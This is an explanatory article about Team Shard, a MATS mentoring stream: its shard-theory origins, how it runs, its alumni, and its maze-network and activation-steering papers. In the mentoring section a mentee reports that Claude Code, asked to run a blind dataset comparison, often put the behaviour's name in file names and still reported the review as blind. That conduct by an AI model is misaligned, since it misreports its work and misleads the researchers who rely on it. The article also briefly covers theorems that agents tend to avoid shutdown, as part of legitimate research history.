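# Team Shard: how Alex Turner and Alex Cloud mentor empirical alignment research

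## What is Team Shard, and where did it come from?

Team Shard is a mentoring group for new researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Alex Turner leads the group and Alex Cloud is co-mentor. It is part of MATS, a programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with experienced ones, and participants spend about three months on a research project under the two mentors. The group is best known for its work on steering vectors and gradient routing. Steering vectors are lists of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal computations to change its behaviour without retraining. Gradient routing is a training method that researchers use to control which parts of a network each piece of data can change. The group is named after shard theory, a view that Turner and fellow researcher Quintin Pope developed in 2022 about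 how trained systems acquire goals.

Team Shard does empirical alignment research, testing ideas by running experiments on trained models, while some other alignment researchers mainly argue and prove theorems. Much alignment research first appears on LessWrong, a public forum where readers vote and comment on posts but there is no formal peer review. The record of the group's first year consists largely of such posts and Turner's later recollections.

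MATS began as SERI MATS, and *MATS Summer 2023 Retrospective*, by Rocket, Gil and colleagues, gives its full name as ML Alignment & Theory Scholars. It runs in numbered cohorts, such as 3.0 and 4.0. According to *Winter 2023*, MATS's page on the 3.0 cohort, the main phase lasts ten to twelve weeks, full time, and promising mentees may apply for a funded extension of six to twelve months. MATS used to call its mentees scholars and now calls them fellows. A stream is the group of mentees who work on the research agenda of one mentor or mentoring pair, and MATS compares applying to streams with applying to PhD supervisors. The programme also employs research managers, who meet most mentees every week to help with planning and stuck projects. The 3.0 cohort had 58 mentees and 17 mentors, while MATS's *Summer 2026* gives figures of 120 mentees and 100 mentors for that later cohort.

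### The two mentors

Turner worked on theory before he began mentoring. His website's account of his past work starts in 2018 with impact measures, rules that penalise an AI system for large side effects. His own version penalised a system for changing its ability to achieve a range of randomly generated objectives. He then proved that in many environments most reward functions make it optimal for an agent to keep its options open, which includes not getting shut down. In October 2024, he wrote that the papers treat reward as the agent's goal, an assumption he now rejects, and that he sometimes fantasises about retracting one of them. From November 2023, he mentored while working as a research scientist at Google DeepMind.

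Cloud has a PhD in statistics from North Carolina State University and did applied work on reinforcement learning at Riot Games and Amazon, according to *Team Shard*, the MATS listing for the stream. He joined the group as a mentee in summer 2024, and Turner and Cloud write that he was its co-mentor one round later.

### Shard theory

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by rewarding some of its actions, and in classical alignment arguments the next question is what goal the agent has ended up with. Turner and Pope came to think that this question was badly framed. In their view, a trained agent has many goals, or "shards", each activated by certain situations, and the active shards together determine its behaviour. Turner gives the example of a friend called Bill. Your concern for Bill probably formed while you could see him, so seeing him is the kind of situation most likely to activate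 it, and people do seem to care more about those in front of them. Applied to AI, the theory makes a testable prediction. An agent rewarded for one thing should also come to value whatever regularly accompanied that thing in training, and should keep pursuing these proxies when they no longer lead to the reward.

### The 2022 status report

That prediction motivated the first experiments under the group's name. *Team Shard Status Report* (Udell, 2022) described them on LessWrong. The GreaterWrong (2022) index of the forum's posts lists David Udell as the author and 9 August 2022 as the date. The core team consisted of Udell, Michael Einhorn and Pope, and did not include Turner. Team Shard was formally part of the MATS stream of John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, and did not yet have its own. It also had a loose circle of collaborators, and Udell joked that its tendrils reached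 far across the Berkeley alignment community.

Udell called the post a very quick summary, written that day, and advised most readers to skip it. It contains more plans than results. The team had three aims: to explain shard theory and register its predictions before testing them, to run reinforcement learning experiments on those predictions, and to improve the tools for looking inside models so that the team could run more informative experiments. In the best case, which Udell put at the 95th percentile, the team would learn how to give an agent chosen values by adjusting when it received reward, and could then examine those values inside the network. GreaterWrong dates the promised explanation, Udell's *Shard Theory: An Overview*, to 11 August, two days after the post.

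The first piece of evidence came from an experiment by someone outside the team, Karolis Ramanauskas. He used an OpenAI agent that could, at its best, craft a diamond pickaxe in Minecraft in four minutes. Normally the agent has to complete intermediate steps to make the pickaxe, so watching it play doesn't show whether it values only the pickaxe or the steps as well. Ramanauskas gave it a full stack of diamonds at the start, and it still punched trees and made basic tools. Udell counted this as evidence for shard theory, but considered it weak for two reasons. The agent's trainers had also given smaller rewards for the intermediate steps, which would explain an attachment to them, and the agent was erratic enough that it might just have been blundering about. Udell thought that even without these problems, the experiment would have yielded only one bit of evidence. The model was also hard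 to run and harder to train further, so the team looked for something more manageable.

The team chose CoinRun, a simple game in which an agent crosses a level to collect a coin, and had already trained an agent to play it well. It planned to put this agent into levels unlike those it had trained on and find out whether it valued only coins, a few of the proxies for coins, or all of them. Shard theory favoured "all of them", and Udell wrote that "only coins" would come close to refuting it. A team member explained in the comments that the experimenters would place several proxies so that going after one meant a detour away from another, and then vary the distances. An agent that goes out of its way to reach a proxy must value it to some degree.

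Another commenter asked whether *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* had already found this sort of thing. In that paper, a CoinRun agent ran to the right-hand end of the level instead of fetching the coin. The team member conceded that the group had not taken enough account of this result in its early planning. The result did not count against shard theory, since an agent that heads for the end of the level has learned a proxy. But it meant that the first stage of the planned work would have been a replication, and the new part, varying the training conditions and recording how the learned values changed, would have come later. The team was dropping CoinRun for text adventures anyway, and expected to learn far more from watching language models that had undergone reinforcement learning.

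The one result the team had produced itself also came from work on language models. It had replicated some core findings of the ROME paper, a study of where such models store facts, on a GPT-style model. After further training on sentences about values, the model seemed to store facts about those sentences in the same internal place as facts such as which city the Eiffel Tower is in. The next step was to get the model to state its reasoning openly. One reader doubted that this would lead where the team hoped, arguing that finding where a model recalls an object's properties is a long way from editing out the model's proxies for reward.

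One commenter made a more basic objection, that most machine learning researchers would expect simple models to follow rough proxies whether or not shard theory was right. Only more capable models could prove the theory wrong, because they might drop the proxies they learned early and aim at something else. Agents that play Minecraft or CoinRun may be too simple to test this. The Minecraft example supports the objection, since an agent that fells trees from habit would look the same as one that values felling trees. Another reader could not see how the theory differed from older worries about mesa-optimisers, systems that training produces and that pursue goals of their own. The team was betting, a team member replied, that the main settings of a training run would be enough to predict which goals the system would acquire. The team member added that most alignment researchers did not expect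 much predictable structure there.

### Turner's move from theory to experiments

Turner's account goes straight from shard theory to a maze-solving network in January 2023 and includes no text-adventure result. He says he gave up theory as his main work at the end of 2022 for three reasons. AI was moving quickly and he wanted to make a concrete difference. He was emotionally tired of arguing with people on LessWrong. And Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, had persuaded him that arguing on the internet achieved little.

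Turner recalls Critch telling him that the way to win people over to his picture of how the world works was to achieve something that was still beyond them and let them see the result. He should mention shard theory when someone asked how he had done it. Turner says this is when he came up with steering vectors.

He wrote this account nearly two years later, and it may be tidier than what happened. Udell's report shows that people under the Team Shard name were already running experiments in August 2022, so the change at the end of the year was more in Turner's own work than in the group's ambitions. A technique that works gets its inventor a hearing, but it may work for reasons unrelated to the ideas that suggested it, so Critch's recipe is an imperfect way to test a theory. Turner still thinks shard theory is broadly correct. He regrets that he and Pope did not set it out as a list of plain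 claims, which critics could have attacked more easily, and he wishes they had called it a "frame". He also thinks it fits chatbots less naturally than agents.

### The cohorts since 2023

Turner has mentored for MATS since the 3.0 cohort, in the winter of 2022–23. MATS lists Udell among the mentees on that cohort's steering-vector project. The table shows the stream's main work in each cohort.

| Cohort | Season | Main project | Mentors |
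|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | Winter 2022–23 | Goals inside a maze-solving network; steering vectors in the language model GPT-2-XL | Turner |
| 4.0 | Summer 2023 | Not identified | Turner |
| 5.0 | Winter 2023–24 | Bringing out hidden behaviours of language models without labelled examples | Turner |
| 6.0 | Summer 2024 | Gradient routing | Turner (Cloud a mentee) |
| 7.0 | Winter 2025 | Removing capabilities so that they are harder to retrain | Turner and Cloud |
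| 8.0 | Summer 2025 | How training on a model's outputs can distort its written reasoning; recontextualization, a change to reinforcement learning meant to curb misbehaviour | Turner and Cloud |
| 9.0 | January to March 2026 | Not identified | Turner and Cloud |
| 10.0 | June to August 2026 | Not identified | Turner and Cloud (as announced) |

The evidence for a few of these entries is thin. For 4.0, SERI MATS announced Turner as a mentor, and MATS's *Summer 2023* lists activation engineering, the wider field that includes steering vectors, among the cohort's research areas, but neither source links a project to the stream. MATS's *Winter 2024* lists gradient routing with its four mentees, including Cloud, which would make it a 5.0 project. The table places it in 6.0, in summer 2024, because Turner and Cloud both worked on it and their page puts it there. For 9.0, the evidence comes from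 *MATS 9 Retrospective & Advice* by Kane (2026), a mentee who worked with both mentors that winter but does not name the project. For 10.0, Turner and Cloud call for applicants in *Team Shard*.

Turner left Google DeepMind on 9 June 2026, just as that summer cohort was beginning. He explains in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* that he left because Google had signed a Pentagon deal without binding limits on autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. He is now an independent researcher working on ways to train fixed regularities into a model's behaviour. Cloud works on alignment science at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. MATS still lists both men as mentors of the stream, which is based in the San Francisco Bay Area. The stream invites applicants to look for new techniques or propose other conceptually motivated experiments. Those interested in theory can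 help to formalize shard theory mathematically, which Turner and Pope left undone in 2022.

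## How do the mentors choose projects and run a week?

In winter 2026, Team Shard's mentees spent about five of the programme's twelve weeks looking for a project. Boyd Kane, one of the mentees, gave the most detailed account of that cohort. Kane had written software for satellites and had a master's degree in computer science and robotics, but had never used a GPU, the kind of chip researchers use to train and run AI models.

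Little has been published about how the stream works from week to week. Kane wrote the only long account by a former mentee, the mentors' own descriptions are mostly recruiting material, and neither Turner nor Cloud seems to have published a guide to how they supervise. Much of what follows therefore relies on Kane's memory of one cohort.

### Finding a project

During those five weeks the mentees ran small experiments to see which ideas were worth pursuing, until they found a project that excited them. The mentors explicitly encouraged them to follow up their own ideas. Kane's impression was that mentees in most other streams looked at one or two projects for up to two weeks and then got to work. Kane saw those streams only from outside, so the difference may be smaller than this suggests.

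Five weeks is a large share of a twelve-week programme to spend on the search, but it may save time overall, because a small test takes only a day or two and a bad project can use up all the time that is left. The search still leaves only seven weeks for the main work, and Kane's project ran well past them. MATS (2026) lists a talk by Kane and Jo Jiao at the cohort's symposium on 28 March, about uncovering misaligned language models by retraining a limited number of their parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Kane then took the funded extension and, with a co-author, submitted a paper to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, planning to add stronger results afterwards.

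Kane ruled out two ideas without running experiments. Other fellows mentioned over dinner that someone else was already working on the same thing but had not yet published. The cohort had 87 fellows and more than 50 mentors, so this kind of help came more from MATS as a whole than from Team Shard.

### The Thursday review

The rest of the week built up to Thursday morning, when Kane and a teammate had just under an hour to present the past week's experiments, discuss the results with the mentors and plan the next week. A team lunch and other activities followed. Some mentees told Kane that Friday felt like a strange limbo.

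Kane and the teammate presented from slides. Kane recommends keeping one deck for the whole programme and adding each week's slides at the front, so that earlier results are easy to find when a question comes up. Kane also recommends using dozens of slides rather than crowding a few, and including an appendix with examples of the prompts and training data, so that mentors can spot faults that a summary chart would hide.

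Kane found the mentors' precise criticism extremely valuable, but also "a little soul-crushing" when it showed that a full day had gone into something that could never have worked. The mentors kept pushing the mentees to be faster and more ambitious. Kane had already felt fast and ambitious, but came to agree that there was a lot of room to improve on both.

With weekly reviews, a mistake made on Friday can go unnoticed for six days. Both mentors had full-time jobs and were usually hard to reach, but they had patches of free time for questions on Slack. Kane advises answering a mentor's message at once, because the mentor is probably free then and midweek feedback is valuable. Kane also regrets not keeping a log of mistakes. Kane repeated some errors in setting up experiments several times, despite feeling sure each time that they wouldn't happen again, and otherwise sound experiments had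 to be rerun.

### Speed and what limits it

Early in the programme, Kane struggled to run enough experiments, so Kane started a batch at midnight and read the results in the morning. Kane later noticed that 32 GPUs running for half an hour do as much work as two running for eight hours, at about the same price. With the shorter runs, results arrived while the question was still fresh, and Kane could fit several rounds into a day.

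MATS gave each fellow $1,000 a week for computing that winter, and Kane and the teammate asked for another $3,000. A few fellows who did reinforcement learning spent more than $40,000 in three months. Before the programme, Kane assumed a salary would have covered such experiments without MATS, but no longer thinks so. The budget has since grown to $2,000 a week for the summer 2026 cohort, according to Kane, and MATS offers up to $16,000 a month on its technical tracks for the cohort that starts in January 2027.

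Once computing was plentiful, the limit was Kane's own attention. Kane wrote code with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and could supervise two experiments at a time. When Kane tried four, all of them had critical logical flaws because Kane could not keep them all in mind. When Kane asked for a blind comparison of two datasets, in which the reviewer should not know what behaviour to look for, Claude would often put the name of the behaviour in the file name and then report that the review had been blind. The speed the mentors ask for is only useful if someone catches mistakes like these, and the mentors are unlikely to catch them all in a weekly one-hour meeting.

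### How much time do the mentors give?

In *Apply for Alignment Mentorship from TurnTrout and Alex Cloud*, Turner and Cloud promise some of the highest mentor investment of any MATS stream and contrast it with a half-hour weekly call with a remote mentor. Published descriptions of that investment differ.

| Date | Source | Weekly time with mentors |
|---|---|---|
| By January 2026 | Turner and Cloud, recruiting for that summer | About 45 minutes with each mentor for every mentee, plus a team lunch in person |
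| January to March 2026 | Kane, as a mentee | Just under an hour of project review for a pair, plus Slack |
| May 2026 | Turner and Cloud, on Turner's website | About 45 minutes with Turner, "sporadic" meetings with Cloud, plus the lunch |
| September 2026 | MATS, in its listing of the stream | More than two hours of one-to-ones |

Two 45-minute meetings total an hour and a half. Adding the Thursday review would bring the total above two hours, but the review isn't a one-to-one because a teammate is present. Kane's advice post doesn't mention separate individual meetings, but it may have just left them out. The sentence about sporadic meetings may also be older than the page it appears on. Cloud's share of the mentoring seems to have varied between cohorts and mentees. In a testimonial on Turner and Cloud's page, Alex Infanger, a mentee in winter 2025, describes working closely with Cloud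 and credits him with teaching everything from experiment design to writing.

According to MATS, the stream's ideal candidate has an academic background in machine learning or another quantitative field, has experience with machine learning projects, programs well and can write up results as a paper. Kane's admission suggests that the mentors treat these as preferences rather than requirements. Mentees can take problems that aren't about the research itself to their research manager, whom Kane compares to a life coach specialising in research.

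The group also spends time together away from the research. In summer 2025 the mentees lifted weights together every Wednesday and Thursday, and on the winter 2026 cohort's last day Turner was leading sessions for the whole programme. Kane remembers hikes, workouts and brainstorming, and thought Team Shard had an unusually strong sense of being a team. This may help with the search for projects. Turner and Cloud quote an unnamed former mentee who says Turner's calm made it feel low-risk to have lots of ideas and change direction often.

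### What do other mentors advise?

Much of this is common practice. In *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research*, Perez (2024) describes his norms for projects he supervises from Anthropic, which also include a weekly meeting with slides and proposed next steps. He also asks junior collaborators for a written update after each full day of work, so that he can step in before the next meeting. His main principle is to reduce uncertainty as fast as possible. He recommends testing an idea first by prompting a chatbot, then adding worked examples to the prompt, then generating many answers and keeping the best. Retraining a model comes next, and reinforcement learning is the last resort. Frequent experiments should take no more than about 16 hours, so that they can run overnight.

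Neel Nanda, a MATS mentor who leads a Google DeepMind team studying the inner workings of models, advises beginners to spend two to four weeks on throwaway projects of one to five days each. He then recommends working in sprints of one or two weeks and dropping the project at the end of a sprint unless it looks truly promising. He suggests spending at least an hour after every small project reviewing what went wrong and what to do differently, which is close to the mistake log that Kane wished for.

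Nanda also planned five weeks of exploration for the same winter 2026 cohort. About 32 candidates would go through an online phase in the autumn, part-time at first and ending in a two-week research sprint in pairs, and about eight of them would go on to the twelve weeks in person. His candidates explore before the programme while competing for places, which he warns some people find very stressful. Team Shard's mentees already have their places when they explore, but their exploration uses up programme time.

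The clearer difference is who chooses the direction. Perez says he often sets it himself for people on their first research project, and judges them more on how well they carry it out. Nanda tells beginners not to worry yet about research taste, the judgement of which problems are worth working on, and to get a problem from a mentor if they need one. Turner and Cloud ask mentees for their own ideas from the start. Ariana Azarbal, a mentee in summer 2025, says she learned on Team Shard to form her own opinions about alignment and turn them into testable hypotheses. A beginner who searches for a problem practises a skill that other mentors postpone, but may spend weeks on ideas that an experienced researcher would quickly dismiss. That risk makes the Thursday criticism more important here than in a stream where the mentor chooses the problem.

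The claim that mentor investment is unusually high is harder to confirm. Nanda offers each pair an hour and a half a week. Team Shard's mentors give more than that according to their January figures, but less according to Kane's description.

### Working hours

Kane usually worked from about nine in the morning until eleven or midnight, with breaks, and found this surprisingly sustainable because MATS took care of meals, housing and errands. Kane first wrote that most mentees worked 10 to 12 hours a day from Monday to Friday, sometimes 14, plus a few hours at the weekend, but corrected this in a footnote after most of the mentees Kane asked disagreed and said that Kane had been working longer hours than average.

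Kane also describes "war mode", in which people work incredibly hard, without much thought of money or promotion, and lose interest in most other things. Kane saw it in many people at MATS, especially the mentors from Anthropic, but does not name anyone.

This worried several readers. One doubted that anyone could keep it up for years, and thought people in war mode might find it hard to judge whether the work was worth doing, a judgment that matters most for safety staff at a leading AI company. Another listed exhaustion and losing sight of the bigger picture as risks. A third reader disagreed, suggesting that some people simply prefer research to other activities and burn out only if they don't enjoy it. Kane agreed that the attitude didn't sound sustainable over years. Kane also acknowledged that the description may have been misread or cherry-picked, since Kane had never worked full-time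 in person with several employees of the leading companies.

The worry about judgement matters in a stream that puts so much emphasis on choosing the right project. Perez also thinks hard work helps a lot in empirical research, because it is often unclear which of many reasonable ideas will work. But he advises people to increase their hours over months or years, and only when it feels comfortable. Twelve weeks is too short to show whether someone can sustain a pace.

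### What do former mentees go on to do?

Turner and Cloud list several former mentees. Lisa Thiergart, from the winter 2022–23 cohort, became a research lead at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation. She is now a senior director at the SL5 Task Force, a security group. Jacob Goldman-Wetzler, from the summer 2024 cohort, accepted an offer from Anthropic. Luke Marks went to Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, after the summer 2025 cohort. Several others joined Anthropic's fellowship programme.

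In their testimonials, Thiergart calls the experience life-changing, and Goldman-Wetzler says it gave him the skills and confidence to work in AI safety full-time. Bruce Lee, who took part in winter 2025, learned how to make progress "when everyone in the room is uncertain". Infanger doubts that mentees would grow as much in a PhD, an internship or another MATS stream, though no mentee can directly compare the same three months in two programs.

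The mentors chose these examples and don't give the total number of mentees. A photograph on Turner's website shows the four mentees of summer 2024, and the list of jobs includes two of them, Cloud and Goldman-Wetzler. The other two may have done just as well, but the page doesn't list their jobs. An employer's name also doesn't show what a person works on. MATS published details of three alumni who described their work as AI capabilities, and two of them were training models at Anthropic.

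Figures for MATS as a whole are more systematic, but they don't separate out individual streams. Richards reported in 2024 that 72 alumni of the first four cohorts (46%) had answered a survey, and that 78% of those respondents were doing alignment research or related work, whether in a job, in an internship or independently. MATS reported that mentees in the winter 2023–24 cohort rated their mentorship 8.1 out of 10 on average, and that 38% called it the most valuable part of the programme.

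In a newer survey, from the third quarter of 2025, MATS asked 123 respondents what they credited for the programme's effect on their careers. Research or technical skill got 32 mentions, a stronger CV 30, professional connections 24 and a mentor's reference 21, yet connections and the CV rank above skill in the written summary. The breakdown by employer is also doubtful, since it places 94% of one cohort's respondents at AI safety organisations and 100% at frontier labs. MATS warns that engaged and successful alumni were more likely to respond, and treats the results as an upper bound.

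### Would they have got there anyway?

Even a complete survey would leave this question open. MATS (2026) reports from its own records that about 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 cohort and about 120 received offers. Applicants first had to pass central screening, and each stream then ranked the people it wanted. Anyone who gets through this process would probably have had good prospects without MATS. Cloud, for example, already had his doctorate and industry experience when he arrived as a mentee.

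*Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (Thomas-Walters, 2026) audited 17 programmes, including MATS, and found that none had published a comparison with rejected applicants or any other control group. Thomas-Walters considers MATS one of the more open programmes, but notes that 30% of its surveyed alumni would have taken part without a stipend. People that motivated are the most likely to have entered the field anyway.

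The proposed remedy is to compare applicants who only just got in with those who only just missed. If the ranking near the cut-off is mostly noise, the two groups should be about equally able, and a later difference in their careers would be evidence of the programme's effect. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* gives this some support, reporting that information from applications accounted for 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' later ratings across three cohorts. But only admitted mentees have ratings, so the figures cannot show how those mentees differ from rejected applicants. The ratings are also crude, since MATS found that a single overall impression explained 60 to 70% of the variation in scores meant to measure four separate qualities.

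Ryan Kidd of MATS replied to Thomas-Walters that the programme mainly aims to get talented people into AI safety careers sooner. He cited the earlier alumni survey, in which 78% said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. He opposed a commenter's suggestion to admit applicants by lottery, because the mentors are volunteers who want to choose whom they work with. Thomas-Walters answered that a comparison using past applications would not require any mentor to take a different mentee. His answer is convincing, and the comparison would also work for a programme that aims to speed up careers, since the date of a first job is easy to observe.

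Team Shard has too few mentees to run such a comparison on its own. Thomas-Walters would pool several programmes for the same reason, which could show whether mentoring programmes help in general but would show little about any single pair of mentors. One commenter objected that a programme may exist mainly for its three or so best participants, and that a comparison near the cut-off would miss them. Thomas-Walters replied that the strongest applicants are the most likely to have succeeded without help. This matters for Team Shard because the people its mentors name are probably among its strongest.

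## How did the maze and steering-vector posts become papers?

Turner's first MATS cohort led to two LessWrong posts in spring 2023 that later became papers. The first, on 11 March, described a network that solves mazes. The second, on 13 May, applied a trick from the maze project to GPT-2-XL, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. The GPT-2 paper came out in August and the maze paper in October.

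### Why does the mouse ignore the cheese?

The team took an already trained maze network from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the paper a commenter had raised under Udell's 2022 report. The network has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers, which process an image patch by patch. At each step it receives a picture of the whole maze and moves a mouse one square or leaves it where it is. The mouse starts in the bottom-left corner. In training, the cheese was always somewhere in the top-right five-by-five squares, and the network learned to reach it almost every time. When the cheese is elsewhere, the mouse sometimes reaches it and sometimes heads for the top right instead.

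In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) explain this by saying that the network learned several goals and that the maze determines which one it pursues. They used about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and the corner split at a fork. They predicted the mouse's choice with 82.4% accuracy from three distances: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, and both the path distance and the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese. Always guessing "cheese" would have been right 71.4% of the time.

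The last of these matters most for shard theory. An agent that only wanted its reward soon should care how many steps away the cheese is, not how close it looks. Turner had proposed testing this before the project began, because shard theory suggested that seeing the cheese nearby would activate the goal of getting it. The effect appeared but was fragile. When the team repeated the analysis on a second set of 10,000 runs, straight-line distance from the fork did not help predict the outcome in some of the regressions, and they did not know why.

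### How did the predictions fare?

Shortly before the maze post, Turner, under his username TurnTrout, published *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results*, inviting readers to guess what the team had found. He promised to publish the results whether or not they were impressive. But the post tested readers' foresight more than the team's, because the team had already finished its first round of experiments and its members had kept their own forecasts private, to be published later.

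Several readers correctly predicted that the mouse would head for the top right unless the cheese was near, but they disagreed about what was inside the network. One gave a 60% probability to several goals that depend on the situation, and another gave 99% to something stranger. The team concluded that there were several goals, though it was judging a question it had posed itself.

Another reader was 75% confident that the team could not easily steer the mouse to the top-left or bottom-right of very large mazes, with one success in three as the threshold. Without running the statistics, Turner later guessed that the success rate was roughly 50% for the top left and 14% for the bottom right, so the forecast probably held only for the bottom right. One commenter asked whether the team had written down what it would expect if its assumptions were wrong, because otherwise a wrong forecast is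 easy to explain away.

### Subtracting the cheese

The team next tried to change the mouse's behaviour without retraining the network. Turner's first idea worked:

1. Show the network a maze with cheese, with the mouse on its starting square, and record the activations at a layer about halfway through.
2. Show it the same maze without cheese and record the same layer.
3. Subtract the second set of activations from the first to get the "cheese vector".
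4. Put the cheese back, let the mouse run, and subtract the cheese vector from that layer at every step.

The real layer has 32,768 activations, but suppose it had only two, and they were (1, 3) with cheese in the maze and (0, 2) without. The cheese vector would be the difference, (1, 1). Subtracting it would turn (0, 0) into (−1, −1), and the network would continue computing from there.

Across 100 mazes, subtracting the cheese vector cut the median probability of turning towards the cheese at the fork from 0.81 to 0.03. Adding random numbers of similar size made the mouse's movements incoherent, so the cheese vector's effect did not come only from disturbing the network.

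Subtracting the vector seems to hide the cheese from the network rather than weaken the mouse's general tendency to seek it. Adding the vector did not make the mouse seek cheese more strongly. A vector from one maze usually had no effect in another unless the cheese was in nearly the same place. Peli Grietzer, one of the mentees, suggested that the subtraction stops the network from detecting cheese at the location it occupied in the original maze. After the subtraction, the mouse often, but not always, moved as it would in a maze without cheese.

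### Moving the goal with one number

The same layer has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid that roughly corresponds to the maze. Grietzer noticed that channel 55 had positive values where the cheese was and negative ones elsewhere. He and Turner looked through all the channels and found eleven that tracked the cheese this way. Channel 55's values usually peak at about 0.6. Setting one of them to +5.5 often sends the mouse to the matching part of the maze.

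Mini and colleagues tested what information the eleven channels carry by replacing the channels' activations with those from a different maze. The mouse's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore carry mostly the cheese's location, but also some other information.

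Control is weaker in large mazes and at squares far from the route between the bottom-left and top-right corners. Mini and colleagues measured it by the geometric mean of the probabilities that the mouse takes each correct step towards the target. In 13-by-13 mazes this was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all eleven channels. These are per-step probabilities, so at 0.647 the mouse would complete a ten-step route without a pause or wrong turn only about 1% of the time. Moving the real cheese worked better than either edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking the cheese that the team did not find.

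One commenter asked why the team called channel 55 part of the mouse's motivation, when it might only represent the mouse's belief about where the cheese is. Turner replied that any motivation must be built from simple parts like this one. But he agreed that editing beliefs would not be a reliable way to control an agent that makes complicated plans. This limits what the maze can show about more capable systems, where it matters a great deal whether an edit changes the system's goals or only its beliefs.

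### From the maze to GPT-2

Turner thought early on that the same subtraction might work on language models. He gave a 60% chance that it could quickly remove or modify a language model's values without retraining. He lowered this to 35% on 4 March 2023, after other vectors had failed in the maze, and raised it to 65% five days later after new results. He has since called this his most successful prediction ever, and has described it as a 60% chance that the technique would be "a big deal" for language models. His published forecast was narrower, and he said at the time that it didn't cover whether the technique would work well or reliably.

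The method, activation addition, follows one formula:

**new activations = old activations + coefficient × (activations for prompt A − activations for prompt B)**

The user chooses the two prompts, the layer and the coefficient, which sets the strength. GPT-2-XL has 1,600 activations for each word or piece of a word at each layer. In an invented example with only two, "Love" gives (4, 1) and "Hate" gives (3, 3). The difference is (1, −2), and a coefficient of 5 turns it into (5, −10). If the first word of the user's text has activations (2, 6), adding the vector changes them to (7, −4), and the model continues from there.

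When the team added "Love" minus "Hate" at this strength before layer 6, the model completed "I hate you because" with a declaration of love instead of an insult. The team also made a "wedding" vector and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. Perplexity fell by 12.5% on sentences about weddings and barely changed on sentences about shipping. Putting the word "weddings" in front of the text instead lowered perplexity about as much on the wedding sentences but raised it by 13% on the shipping sentences. The team admitted that nobody would write such a crude prompt in practice. The comparison suggests that adding a vector differs from adding a word, but not that it works better than good prompting.

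The post also showed failures. The team spent an hour trying to find a vector that made the model speak French, without success. Adding "Love" without subtracting "Hate" gave rather unloving text. When the team tried to make the model follow the word "goose" with a special phrase, it produced gibberish. One wedding vector broke the model at a coefficient of 100, while an anger vector still worked at 2,000, and the team could not explain the difference. The examples that worked were the best of three attempts.

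The term "steering vector" is older than this work. Subramani, Suresh and Peters used it in 2022 for vectors that made a smaller GPT-2 produce a chosen sentence, but they found each vector by slow optimisation. Image researchers had already made faces smile by adding the difference between the averages for smiling and unsmiling faces. The team's contribution was to steer a language model using only the difference between two prompts. Li and colleagues independently developed a similar method in 2023, using labelled examples to make a model more truthful.

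### What did the papers add?

| Project | Post | Paper | Main additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze network | 11 March 2023, with follow-ups on 31 March and 20 April | October 2023 | Measurements of control across whole mazes, and a clearer test of the eleven channels |
| Activation addition | 13 May 2023 | August 2023, later retitled | Tests on ordinary web text and factual questions, then on newer models |
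| Contrastive Activation Addition | 2 January 2024 | December 2023 | The paper came before the post |

For the language-model paper, *Activation Addition*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) tested the wedding vector on 300,000 web documents. The vector reduced perplexity more when wedding words were more frequent, but only by about 4% even in the documents where they were most frequent, much less than on the sentences in the post. In another test, more than 90% of 200 steered continuations of one prompt mentioned weddings, compared with about 2% without steering. The vector had almost no effect on answers to general knowledge questions.

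Turner and colleagues later retitled the paper *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering* and added tests on two models from Meta, OPT and Llama 3. When they tried to turn positive text negative with OPT, activation addition succeeded 43% of the time, compared with 31% for prompting and 18% with no intervention. Another method, PREADD, succeeded 63% of the time. PREADD also did better at turning negative text positive, although Turner and colleagues call their own results state of the art. They have a better case that activation addition does less damage to the text. Every method made the text less fluent, by a factor of 1.5 to 3 for activation addition and about 7 for PREADD.

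Both papers relied on people who had not written the original posts. Mrinank Sharma drafted most of the maze paper, and Austin Meek ran further analyses. The activation addition paper was based on the GPT-2 post, much of which David Udell wrote and edited. Gavin Leech joined as technical writer, wrote the main text from the post, formalized the method and designed new experiments.

Turner came up with the main ideas in both projects: the cheese vector, the single-number edit and activation addition. The mentees also made substantial contributions. Ulisse Mini devised the plots of the mouse's choices that corrected some of the team's mistaken ideas about its behaviour, and Grietzer found channel 55. Monte MacDiarmid, an independent researcher, wrote much of the code, and Lisa Thiergart worked on where in the text to add the vectors. In winter 2026, by contrast, mentees spent five weeks looking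 for their own ideas.

### Contrastive Activation Addition

A vector made from two prompts may pick up accidental differences between them. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) reduced this problem by averaging over hundreds of pairs. The prompts in each pair had the same multiple-choice question but different answer letters, one for a behaviour such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and one for its opposite. The team, which included Turner, wrote that the original method did not work consistently across behaviours or prompts.

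The paper by Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) came from two MATS streams in summer 2023, Evan Hubinger's and Team Shard, according to Alex Turner's list of credits. Hubinger, of Anthropic, supervised Nina Rimsky, who now publishes as Nina Panickssery and had the idea of using many pairs. Turner supervised Nick Gabrieli and Julian Schulz, so the paper was at least one of the projects from his stream's 4.0 cohort. ACL, a leading conference on language processing, published it in 2024 and gave it an Outstanding Paper Award.

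The results were stronger than for GPT-2, though uneven. On the larger of two Llama 2 chat models, adding a vector for corrigibility, or willingness to accept correction, raised the average probability of the corrigible answer from 57% to 83%. Instructing the model to be corrigible raised it to 79%, and doing both raised it to 93%. But adding the sycophancy vector slightly lowered the probability of the sycophantic answer on that model, from 63% to 60%. Finetuning, or further training on examples, was also a strong alternative, and adding steering to it pushed behaviour further in both directions for only three of the seven behaviours.

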